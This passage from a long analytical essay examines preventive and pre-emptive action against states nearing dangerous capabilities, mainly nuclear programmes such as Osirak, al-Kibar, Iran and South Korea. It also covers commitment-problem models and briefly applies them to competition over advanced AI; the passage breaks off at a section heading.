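# Pre-emptive action against a developer nearing a dangerous capability threshold

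## What counts as acting early, and the reasoning behind it

A state acts early against a developer nearing a dangerous capability when it tries to prevent a rival from acquiring that capability while prevention is still possible. The developer may be a state, a programme or a company. It crosses the threshold when it has the capability, or when nobody can any longer prevent it from acquiring it. Nearly all the experience comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, the United States has pressed allies to give up weapons work, and both have attacked Iran's nuclear sites. More recently, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, in part to slow its work on artificial intelligence, and some writers have proposed that states sabotage one another's attempts to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every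 intellectual task).

A state watching a rival approach the threshold can act now, or it can let the rival cross and then try to deter it from using the capability. If it acts, it may fight a war over a weapon its rival would never have finished, or give a hesitant rival a reason to finish it. If it waits, it may face an armed rival it can no longer coerce. The harm from acting is immediate and visible, while the danger lies in the future and may never arrive, so arguments about these cases depend heavily on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

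### Preventive and pre-emptive force

In strict usage, pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force is used against a capability that may become dangerous later. Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the 1967 war is the standard example of pre-emption. Force against an unfinished weapons programme is almost always preventive, because the weapon doesn't exist yet. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, describes preventive war in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* as simple fear of the future, in which a state sees a rival growing and concludes that a fight in five years would be worse than a fight today.

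Governments have a good reason to call their strikes "preemptive". The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence, and lawyers who extend that right to the moment before an attack usually insist that the attack be imminent. So when Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Israeli defence minister, Israel Katz, announced a "preemptive strike", as TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran, why does the US 'preemptive' strike doctrine sound hollow again?* (2026) reported. The Bush administration had used the same language about Iraq in 2003, and the Israeli military had used it about its strikes on Iran in June 2025.

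Lawyers disagree about whether Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran were legal. Marko Milanovic of Reading University, whose view appears in The Times of Israel's *Do Tehran's nuclear program and terror proxies legally justify Israel's attack*, thinks a state may strike first only if its enemy is able to attack, intends to, and this is the last opportunity to stop it. Iran had no nuclear weapon, which he considers enough to defeat Israel's case. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel was responding to an imminent attack and acted lawfully. Contributors to Just Security, a law and policy forum, think this debate rests on a mistaken premise, because Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict and the strikes were a new phase of it.

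The loose usage has some justification beyond salesmanship. Milanovic's "last opportunity" condition concerns the defender's options, and the last good moment to destroy a weapon may come long before anyone plans to use it. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a state can hardly wait for its rival to test a bomb, because a failed attack after that could bring a nuclear reply. The strict distinction is still the useful one, because showing that the chance to strike was about to disappear requires different evidence from showing that an enemy attack was imminent.

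### What the instruments are meant to change

A state can try to reduce a developer's ability to build a dangerous capability, its willingness to do so, or both. Diplomatic pressure, the mildest instrument, targets willingness. It leaves the developer's machines in place but aims to convince its leaders that they will lose an alliance or a trading partner if the programme continues. Sanctions add to those losses, and if they cut deeply enough into budgets and imports, they begin to reduce ability as well. Supply denial, through export controls or the seizure of cargoes, targets ability directly. The leaders may want the capability as much as ever but be unable to buy the parts.

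Covert sabotage breaks equipment the developer already has, ideally while leaving its engineers unsure whether the cause was an attack or a design fault. Air strikes destroy equipment openly and on a larger scale, which also humiliates the developer and gives it a public reason to retaliate. An invasion can remove both the weapon and the government that wanted it, but it also does the most harm if the intelligence was wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003.

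People who agree on how much damage a strike would do can still disagree about whether to launch it, because they expect it to affect the target's will to continue in different ways. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister at the time, recalls in his memoir that by mid-2010 Israeli experts expected an attack to set Iran's nuclear work back by several years. He hoped it might end the programme altogether, because Iran would know that Israel could attack again. Dan Meridor, a minister in the same inner group, feared that an attack would make Iran try harder for a bomb, now with the excuse of self-defence.

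Judging any case therefore requires distinguishing three outcomes. Delay means the programme reaches the threshold later than it would have. Abandonment means the developer gives up the capability. Backfire means the developer pursues the capability harder because of the action. Delay and backfire can occur together, as when a strike sets the developer back two years and persuades its leaders to double the budget. Silverstone calls the worst version the preventive war paradox, in which an operation succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure. He applies this description to Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor.

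None of the three is easy to establish. Measuring a delay requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and that estimate often comes from people with a stake in the answer. Abandonment can have causes other than the outside state's actions. In 2010, Barak hoped that Iran might follow Libya, which he says gave up its nuclear ambitions under pressure, or South Africa, where he credits a change of regime. To count South Africa as a success for outside pressure, one would have to show that the pressure produced the new regime or its decision.

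### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War is expensive, so some bargain should leave both sides better off than fighting. A rising state could promise to use its new strength gently, and its worried neighbour could agree to leave it alone. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, shows why such a bargain can fail even when both states are rational, know each other's motives perfectly and agree about who would win.

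In his model two states divide something of fixed value in every period, without end. The rising state, A, proposes a division each time, and the declining state, B, accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in all later ones. Once A has grown stronger it will demand the largest share that B would still rather concede than fight over, and nothing A said earlier can bind it. The best it can credibly offer is therefore the whole prize in the first period, followed by a poor share for B ever after. B compares that with fighting immediately at better odds, and fights if

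δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. In plain words, B attacks when it expects to lose a lot of power compared with what a war would cost it.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. His example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. A rival's new weapon can likewise do harm by forcing years of concessions, without ever being launched.

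Fearon illustrates pre-emption's version of the problem with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. If striking first improves the odds by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division can hold. He doubts that leaders have often reasoned this way, even in July 1914, and thinks preventive motives are a more common cause of war.

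Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind both kinds of war, and his version shows how large the shift in power must be. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of whatever is in dispute, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining one prefers to fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points. Ordinary economic growth seldom shifts the odds that much before the parties can renegotiate, but a weapon that transforms the balance within months could. The argument therefore carries over readily to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's commitment problem to argue that one state's approach to superintelligence carries a significant risk of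 war, which the essay calls pre-emptive but which would be preventive in Fearon's terms.

In theory, a rising state may avoid being attacked by limiting the sources of its new strength, as Fearon notes. For a nuclear programme, that would mean shipping material abroad, dismantling machines and letting inspectors in. Such a limit reassures other states more than a promise would, because breaking it takes time and they can see it happening.

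Fearon's model assumes that the winner of a war settles the matter for good. This assumption deserves more suspicion than it usually gets when people apply the model to weapons programmes. After an air strike, the developer still has its engineers and can rebuild. Two or three years later, the attacker may face the same choice again, against a rival with a fresh grievance. The commitment problem explains why a state may be tempted to act, but not whether the action available to it would work.

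### A simple test

Powell also describes a separate reason for fighting. If the forces needed to deter a rival for ever would cost more than an attempt to eliminate the threat, a state may prefer the attempt. That comparison can be put into a rough test. Let p₀ be the chance that the rival crosses the threshold if left alone, and p₁ the chance that it crosses if acted against. Let H be the harm from a rival that has crossed and must be deterred, including the cost of deterring it, and let A be the cost of acting. Acting pays when

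(p₀ − p₁) × H > A

As a purely illustrative example, suppose the chance of harm is 0.6 without action (p₀) and 0.45 with it, the harm (H) is 100, and the downside of acting (A) is 20. Acting would reduce the expected harm by 0.15 × 100, or 15. That is less than 20, so acting is not worthwhile, even though it would cut the chance of harm by a quarter. To break even, action would have to lower the chance to 0.40, or the harm would have to be about 133.

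If the action backfires, so that p₁ is 0.65, the "gain" is −5, and after adding the cost of acting, the state is 25 worse off than if it had done nothing. Raising H makes this result worse. Advocates of action often argue from how terrible the rival's weapon would be, but that argument supports acting only if they have shown that action would make the weapon less likely.

The approach has a published precedent. Posner (2004), in *Posner [Chicago]: Preventive War*, rejected imminence as an absolute condition for going to war and called for weighing costs and benefits instead. Posner, a federal judge and law professor, accepted that distance in time matters. Future harms may deserve less weight than present ones, though he was unsure that this holds for national catastrophes, and both the likelihood and the size of a distant attack are hard to judge. In his example, an attack with a probability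 of 0.5 and a cost of 100 has an expected cost of 50. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2004), in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, quoted these figures and suggested that the whole blog was a hoax.

*Consequentialism for beginners* (Crooked Timber, 2004) argues that states' mistakes about pre-emptive war tend to favour acting, which is a more damaging objection to the test than that its probabilities are made up. Many dangers that once seemed to call for a first strike went away peacefully, and many wars planned as quick victories became long ones that often ended in defeat. In the test's terms, states tend to set p₀ too high and A too low. The argument applies less to an export ban or a quiet act of sabotage, where A is smaller, though p₀ is still a guess in those cases.

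Two allies can also run the same test and get different answers. Barak told President Obama in 2012 that a nuclear Iran would be "just one more nuclear state" for the United States but could come to threaten Israel's existence. The allies' values of H were far apart, and so were their estimates of A, since Obama thought a strike would damage the coalition he had assembled to pressure Iran.

The test treats crossing the threshold as a yes-or-no event, which hides the value of delay. One remedy is to estimate the chance of crossing before a fixed date. Delay spares the state some years of harm and leaves time for a new government or an agreement to lead the rival to abandon the effort. Without such a change, the rival still crosses the threshold, but later.

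### The window for action

When to act depends partly on how the developer is building its weapon. There are two ways to make the material for a nuclear bomb. One is to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which can raise the share of the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction from less than one per cent to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want. The other is to run a reactor, which turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium that chemists then separate from the spent fuel. A reactor is a large, conspicuous target, and bombing it after start-up risks spreading radioactive material, so an attacker has reason to strike before then. Centrifuges fit into ordinary halls, and a state can scatter them or put them under a mountain.

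Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Building a usable weapon takes longer. *What is the zone of immunity?*, a 2012 analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, estimated that Iran would then need another year or so to make a usable device, and longer still to make a missile warhead. A stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent greatly shortens breakout time, because it is already about nine-tenths of the way to weapons grade.

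Early in a programme, the targets are few and exposed, but the evidence is poor. Every successful nuclear weapons programme has built on civilian research, as the Modern War Institute essay observes, so a state that is cautious enough can justify bombing a peaceful programme. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argued that striking Iran before the window for action closed would hit a latent capability that might eventually lead to a weapon, when no weapons programme yet existed.

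Waiting brings better evidence but makes the targets harder to attack effectively. Barak called the end point of this process the "zone of immunity", which his memoir defines as the point at which the damage and delay Israel could cause would be too small to justify the risks of attacking. The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* reported that he told CNN Iran was entering this zone by building in redundancy and spreading the work over more sites with more hidden elements.

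RUSI found the "zone of immunity" too vague to be very useful. If the aim was to end the programme, Iran was already immune, since General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that an Israeli attack would delay the programme but probably not destroy it. If the aim was delay, nobody had specified how much. RUSI also saw little evidence that Fordow, the enrichment plant about 80 metres underground, was becoming harder to hit. Iran had doubled the number of centrifuges installed there in a few months, but this would make Iran immune only if it could produce weapons-grade material before anyone noticed and responded. That would have taken months, and inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice. RUSI concluded that the zone was mainly a rhetorical device, useful for persuading allies to tighten sanctions.

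The criticism holds against any attempt to infer a date from the state of Iran's facilities alone. Barak's definition in the memoir makes better sense as a version of the test above, in which the window closes when a strike would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify it. That moment depends on the attacker as much as on the target. Obama compared Iran to a bully and urged Israel to wait for a bigger friend who could knock him out in the afternoon. Barak replied that by the afternoon Israel would not be able to give the bully even a black eye, and that no leader could commit himself to what he would do in a year or two. Barak was speaking of an ally's promise and Fearon's problem concerns a rival's, but the difficulty is much the same. American bombs could reach targets that Israeli ones could not, so Israel had to decide about the same programme sooner and on less evidence.

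## Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice bombed a rival's reactor before it could start up. It destroyed Osirak, near Baghdad, in June 1981 and al-Kibar, in the eastern Syrian province of Deir Ezzor, in September 2007. Iraq then secretly built a much larger weapons programme, while Syria, as far as inspectors have found, did not try again. Advocates of bombing nuclear programmes usually cite the 1981 raid as proof that it works, and opponents cite it as proof that bombing makes matters worse.

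### What Osirak could produce

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed to sell it a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, and a smaller companion reactor, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). A reactor like Osirak, whose core sits in a pool of ordinary water, has few spare neutrons to turn uranium into plutonium.

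To make bomb material there, the operators would have had to put 15 to 20 extra uranium elements into the core, pack a "blanket" of uranium around it, then remove the irradiated uranium and chemically separate the plutonium. Reiter collects several estimates of how much plutonium this would have yielded. The last column below divides 5 kg, the amount he says the most advanced bomb design needs, by each estimate.

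| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

These times are minimums, since Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb that used so little material. The US Congressional Research Service was more doubtful than any of the four, and thought producing enough material for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. The CIA thought a blanket could raise output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would struggle to build one without the inspectors or the French noticing. Osirak's potential output therefore depended largely on who was watching it.

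Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were to visit Osirak every two to four weeks. French technicians worked there all the time and filed daily reports. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool, and would have used more fuel than research did. France supplied that fuel and could have cut it off. It had also developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to only 7 per cent, too little for use as the core of a bomb. Iraq refused it, and because Caramel was not yet on the market, France shipped about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent in 1980.

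Sceptics had some evidence that Iraq could obstruct this monitoring. It kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the site, and in January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout that would have blinded any cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on during the 1980 episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. The contract terms, which he gives in his notes, help the sceptics more than either incident. They obliged Iraq to admit French technicians only until 1989, so Iraq could have waited for them to leave. It would still have needed fuel, though, and Imad Khadduri, a scientist in the Iraqi programme, wrote that if Iraq had expelled the foreigners and run the reactor alone, it would soon have run short.

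Israel thought the danger was much nearer. In 1975, Saddam Hussein had called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In April 1979, Israeli agents bombed the reactor cores at a French plant near Toulon, damaging them but not stopping the project. Israel may also have been behind the killing of three engineers who worked for Iraq. After the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs", as Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

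Later evidence suggests that Osirak had a military purpose, as Israel believed, but served it less directly than Israel thought. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq intended to use Osirak to learn how to run a second, uninspected reactor better suited to making plutonium. Israel's attack deprived Iraq of the reactor it planned to learn on, and a bomb from the second reactor would have been many years away.

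On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, along with a hall beneath it where Iraq might also have irradiated uranium. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian but did not destroy the highly enriched fuel.

### The dispute over the raid's effect

The raid has had prominent defenders. Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years, and Bill Clinton, as quoted by iranians.global, called it "a really good thing". Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, argued more cautiously that the raid only set Saddam back, but by just enough. Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, and after its defeat it never had another chance to build one.

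In 2004, Jeremy Tamsett explained how the raid could have done this. After Iraq lost its reactor and France declined to build another, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. Enrichment posed supply and engineering problems that Iraq never overcame. Iraq tried to return to plutonium in 1985 with Project 182, a plan for a secret reactor, but abandoned the work around 1988 without getting past theoretical studies.

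Reiter calls Tamsett's defence of the raid the best one, but argues that it overstates how much plutonium Osirak could make and understates Iraq's progress with enrichment. Tamsett assumed that the reactor could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, about three times the Israeli figure. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and a plan for 1,000. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the programme, expected Iraq to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright estimated that it would have had enough for two by 1995 and for three a year from 1997.

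A stronger objection to Pollack's version is that a bomb needs more than fissile material. In 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not mastered the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and they would have needed both whether the core was plutonium or uranium. Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, has claimed that without the raid Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990. Reiter points out that a smaller and poorer programme would then have had to solve these problems faster than the large one. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is therefore weak evidence that the raid prevented one.

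Critics go further and argue that the raid backfired. Saddam had imprisoned Jafar in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back, told him that Iraq could not keep Israel at bay without a deterrent, and made a secret weapon the programme's goal. By the usual figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards.

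Reiter takes those figures from a 2003 television interview with Hamza and a memoir that Jafar published in 2005. Hamza is a poor witness. After defecting, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called him a "professional liar", and Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated his experiences. Jafar was in a position to know the size of the programme, but he was writing long after it had ended. Even if the figures are right, they are a poor measure of Saddam's determination. Enriching uranium from scratch costs far more than running a reactor bought from France, so the change of method explains part of the rise. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam a reason to want a bomb that had nothing to do with Israel.

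Drawing on newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq stood on the threshold of a weapon. The charge that the raid triggered the weapons programme is serious because she found Iraq's nuclear programme drifting in 1981, with political support for a weapon "inconsistent at best" (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*).

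This conflicts with Reiter's claim, taken from Hamza's memoir, that in December 1979 Saddam personally ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Without the memoir, it is easier to believe that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid, although Saddam's boast of 1975 still shows that he wanted one.

The critics also disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb by 1991. Richard Betts of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in 2006 that it was "very close to producing a nuclear weapon". If so, the raid seems to have backfired badly. Reiter thinks unsolved design problems left Iraq years away. If he is right, the backfire was milder, but this also weakens the claim that the raid saved anyone in the Gulf War. Iraq's fastest route was a crash programme that it began after invading Kuwait in August 1990. It planned to combine uranium from about 50 new centrifuges with the 12 kg that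 France had delivered for Osirak, which the raid had not destroyed. Some UN inspectors thought this could have produced a device by mid-1991, though Reiter doubts it.

On this evidence, the raid closed a slow, closely supervised route to a bomb and pushed Iraq onto a difficult one that no outsiders were monitoring. A delay of 15 years is not credible. Whether the raid hastened or delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done with Osirak intact. He might well have started a secret programme anyway once inspections had frustrated him. Reiter accepts that possibility but thinks Saddam would have started later.

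### How Iraq's secret programme ended

Iraq hid its new programme by staying inside the treaty. Jafar argued that leaving would confirm its enemies' suspicions, so IAEA inspectors kept verifying that Osirak was in ruins while the new programme continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their plants, mask heat sources and build walls that would blow outward in an attack and leave the structure standing. Fuhrmann notes that when American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, many bombs missed, and some plants escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

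Iraq's military defeat ended its nuclear programme more thoroughly than bombing had. Under the ceasefire, the Security Council required Iraq to surrender its nuclear work to inspectors with far wider powers than before, and kept sanctions in place during the search. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant in January 1993, which set back Iraq's effort to separate uranium isotopes magnetically.

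All of this happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait before he had a bomb, not because of the 1981 raid. If he had waited until 1995, and if Albright's estimate was right, the countries that expelled him would have faced an Iraq with enough material for two bombs. Defenders of the raid can fairly say that any delay it caused turned out to be valuable, but nobody in Israel in 1981 could have counted on the invasion that made it valuable.

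### Al-Kibar

Syria's reactor was much better suited to making bombs than Iraq's. According to leaks from American and Israeli officials, summarised by the American nuclear security organisation NTI, it was modelled on a North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Syria had not declared the reactor, so no inspector had ever visited it. Press accounts agree that Israeli agents found the proof by copying photographs of the building's interior from a Syrian official's computer, but the accounts differ on where and when this happened.

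Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's nuclear reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because attacking a sovereign country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor alone in September 2007, before it could operate.

Begin had publicly defended the Osirak raid, but Olmert's government stayed officially silent about the raid in Syria. The usual explanation is that boasting would have pushed President Bashar al-Assad to retaliate, while silence let him pretend that nothing important had happened. Assad had his own reason to keep quiet, since he could not complain of losing a reactor without admitting that he had hidden one. Syria protested only that aircraft had violated its airspace, and it bulldozed the ruins. In 2008 American officials publicly accused Syria of hiding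 a reactor, and Israel acknowledged the raid only in 2018.

Because the building was gone and Syria refused to answer questions, the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the site was "very likely" a reactor. Its information also suggested that North Korea had helped. The IAEA's Board of Governors then found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Little changed until 2024, when the IAEA took samples at three related locations while Assad was still in power. Rebels overthrew him that December, and the new government granted inspectors unrestricted access after a meeting in June 2025.

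Samples from one of the three locations contained processed uranium (Arms Control Association, 2025). In August 2026 inspectors went to a store that the new authorities had disclosed and had to "tear down walls" to reach the hidden material, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods made in Syria, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). A reactor of the Yongbyon type holds about 50 tonnes, so Assad's engineers had roughly a full first load of fuel ready.

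Excavation at the bombed site also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons. He also said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end its finding against Syria.

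These discoveries confirm that Israel hit a reactor, but they don't establish how soon Syria could have had a bomb. Syria would first have had to run the reactor, and would then have needed a plant to separate the plutonium. The IAEA linked one other site to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, says much is still unknown about the separation plans and North Korea's role. It is therefore unclear how long the attack delayed a bomb, though the programme seems to have stopped. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the surviving research and storage sites as mostly inactive.

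### Why Iraq tried harder and Syria stopped

Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor for plutonium, so Israel could halt each country's plutonium work in one raid. That helps explain why both attacks achieved their immediate aim, but not why the two governments behaved so differently afterward.

The maturity of the programmes does not explain the different outcomes either. The Belfer Center brief suggests that an attack is more likely to discourage a state that has barely begun, because starting again looks too expensive, and more likely to provoke one that can already make its own fissile material. Syria, with a single unfinished reactor, fits the first description reasonably well. But Iraq in 1981 also had a single unfinished reactor, which was less suited to making fissile material and needed imported fuel.

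Iraq had money, trained scientists and foreign companies willing to sell to it. After losing its French reactor, it bought centrifuge technology from West Germany, an isotope separation plant from Yugoslavia and other equipment from Japan. Syria was poorer and had relied on North Korea. After 2007 any new delivery from there would have attracted attention, and the IAEA was already asking questions. The exposure of al-Kibar made a second secret reactor much harder to build. Osirak, by contrast, was already public knowledge, and its destruction left the outside world believing that the danger had passed.

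Publicity may have mattered as well. Saddam was publicly humiliated and concluded that he needed a deterrent, while Assad could keep quiet and move on. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to establish that a secret raid backfires less than an announced one. Saddam already wanted a bomb before the raid and faced a large war with Iran, and nobody has produced comparable evidence of what Assad told his scientists.

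Assad did not rebuild the reactor in the three and a half years before Syria's civil war began in 2011. The war explains only why he did not rebuild later, when his government was fighting to survive and had lost control of much of the east. He kept the fuel, hidden behind walls, for the rest of his rule. He may have been preserving the option of a new reactor or concealing evidence of the old one.

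### The law on preventive force

On 19 June 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, considered Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but it imposed no sanctions.

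Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Israel's defenders rely on a looser reading that includes imminent attacks. The attack on Osirak is hard to justify even under that reading. The reactor was not yet running, and by Israel's own estimate Iraq would have had to operate it for more than half a year to make the plutonium, then separate the plutonium and build a weapon. Israel argued that Iraq would be too dangerous once armed, but the Security Council did not accept this as self-defence.

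The Council also had reason to protect the inspection system. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors, while Israel had done neither. If a state that accepts inspections can still expect to be bombed, it has less reason to accept them, and if it refuses, other states lose one of their few ways of learning what it is doing. Iraq's conduct after 1981 partly supports this, since it kept admitting inspectors but did its weapons work in places they never visited.

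A more specific rule, Article 56 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, protects nuclear power stations when an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. Fuhrmann cites it as a ban on attacking nuclear plants, which is broader than its text. Neither Osirak nor al-Kibar was a power station, neither had started up, and Israel has not joined the protocol. The rule does reinforce the practical case for striking early, because it would weigh more heavily against bombing an operating reactor.

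The raid on al-Kibar led to no resolution against Israel, and few leaders criticised it. The legal test had not changed, and Syria was no closer to launching an attack than Iraq had been. But the Syrian government denied that it had a reactor, and it turned out to have broken its agreement with the IAEA. Such a breach is a matter for the IAEA's Board of Governors and the Security Council, and does not entitle other states to bomb. Governments that kept quiet in 2007 may have welcomed the reactor's destruction without accepting that such attacks are lawful.

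The prospect of condemnation has still held states back. It weighed on Bush in 2007, and in the 1980s it was one reason India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Iran continues to object to such attacks on legal grounds. When the IAEA Board closed the Syrian file in September 2026, Iran's delegation condemned Israel's attacks on Syria and called for the attacker to be held accountable (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's own nuclear sites.

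## American pressure on South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

The United States stopped two allies, South Korea and Taiwan, from building nuclear weapons without attacking them. It threatened to withhold loans, reactors and eventually protection, and both governments gave in, though Taiwan tried again after promising to stop. Pakistan also took American money and arms, but it built a bomb anyway. The outcomes depended on how much each government stood to lose and whether the United States needed something else from it more than it needed to stop the weapons program.

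### South Korea's order for a French plant

Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, began to doubt American protection in about 1970, when President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. North Korean commandos had raided Park's residence two years earlier. South Vietnam's collapse in 1975 deepened his doubts. His secret weapons effort, Project 890, was modest. A 1978 CIA report, cited in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011), describes about 50 people working on warheads amid "internal squabbling and technical incompetence". More than 250 others worked on missiles.

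The project had no source of plutonium. In April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, for a reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kg of plutonium a year if it ran without interruption. That would be enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017).

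South Korean officials called the plant a training laboratory and offered to let Americans inspect it. South Korea had also just ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because Canada had made this a condition of selling it a power reactor, so the IAEA would have inspected the plant too. But Myron Kratzer, the State Department official responsible for nuclear matters, told a South Korean visitor that he was concerned about having a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country, however good the inspections were.

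The Americans had time. Park had reportedly told his scientists to build a bomb by 1977, but American intelligence first thought 1980 was more realistic, and in January 1975 estimated only that South Korea could have one within ten years. The United States first established that it could veto the reprocessing of any fuel from reactors it had supplied, and South Korea accepted this that summer. The United States then asked South Korea to cancel the French contract and warned that Congress would otherwise refuse to finance South Korea's reactors. South Korea refused in September and again in October. Its officials were especially bitter that Japan was buying a much larger French plant without American objections.

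*Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a secret memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, recommended pressing South Korea harder to cancel its reprocessing project. The United States would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credit for South Korea's second power reactor, Kori-2, and warn that future nuclear cooperation was at risk. The plan did not include threats to the alliance, but the ambassador was to stress how important cancellation was to relations as a whole. Habib and Lord thought that South Korea was partly bluffing and that it expected the United States to back down first.

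Kratzer's bureau questioned how far the United States could legitimately go in pressing South Korea. The country had joined the treaty, a small reprocessing plant was compatible with peaceful research, and Park might only want the option of building a weapon later. Other officials replied that Park needed the plant whether he wanted a bomb or only the option, so stopping it would work in either case.

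On 2 December 1975, Kissinger chose to put stronger pressure on South Korea. Six weeks later, South Korea's deputy prime minister told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that his government had come a long way towards cancelling its reprocessing contract but still wanted assurances of American help. According to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976), Sneider replied that cancelling quickly would open the way to cooperation. South Korea dropped the contract that month.

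Project 890, the weapons project, continued for almost a year after the loss of the plant. Park suspended it in December 1976, after American officials told his ministers that it endangered the alliance. The United States had threatened only South Korea's credit and reactors when it was trying to stop the plant.

### Why Park gave way

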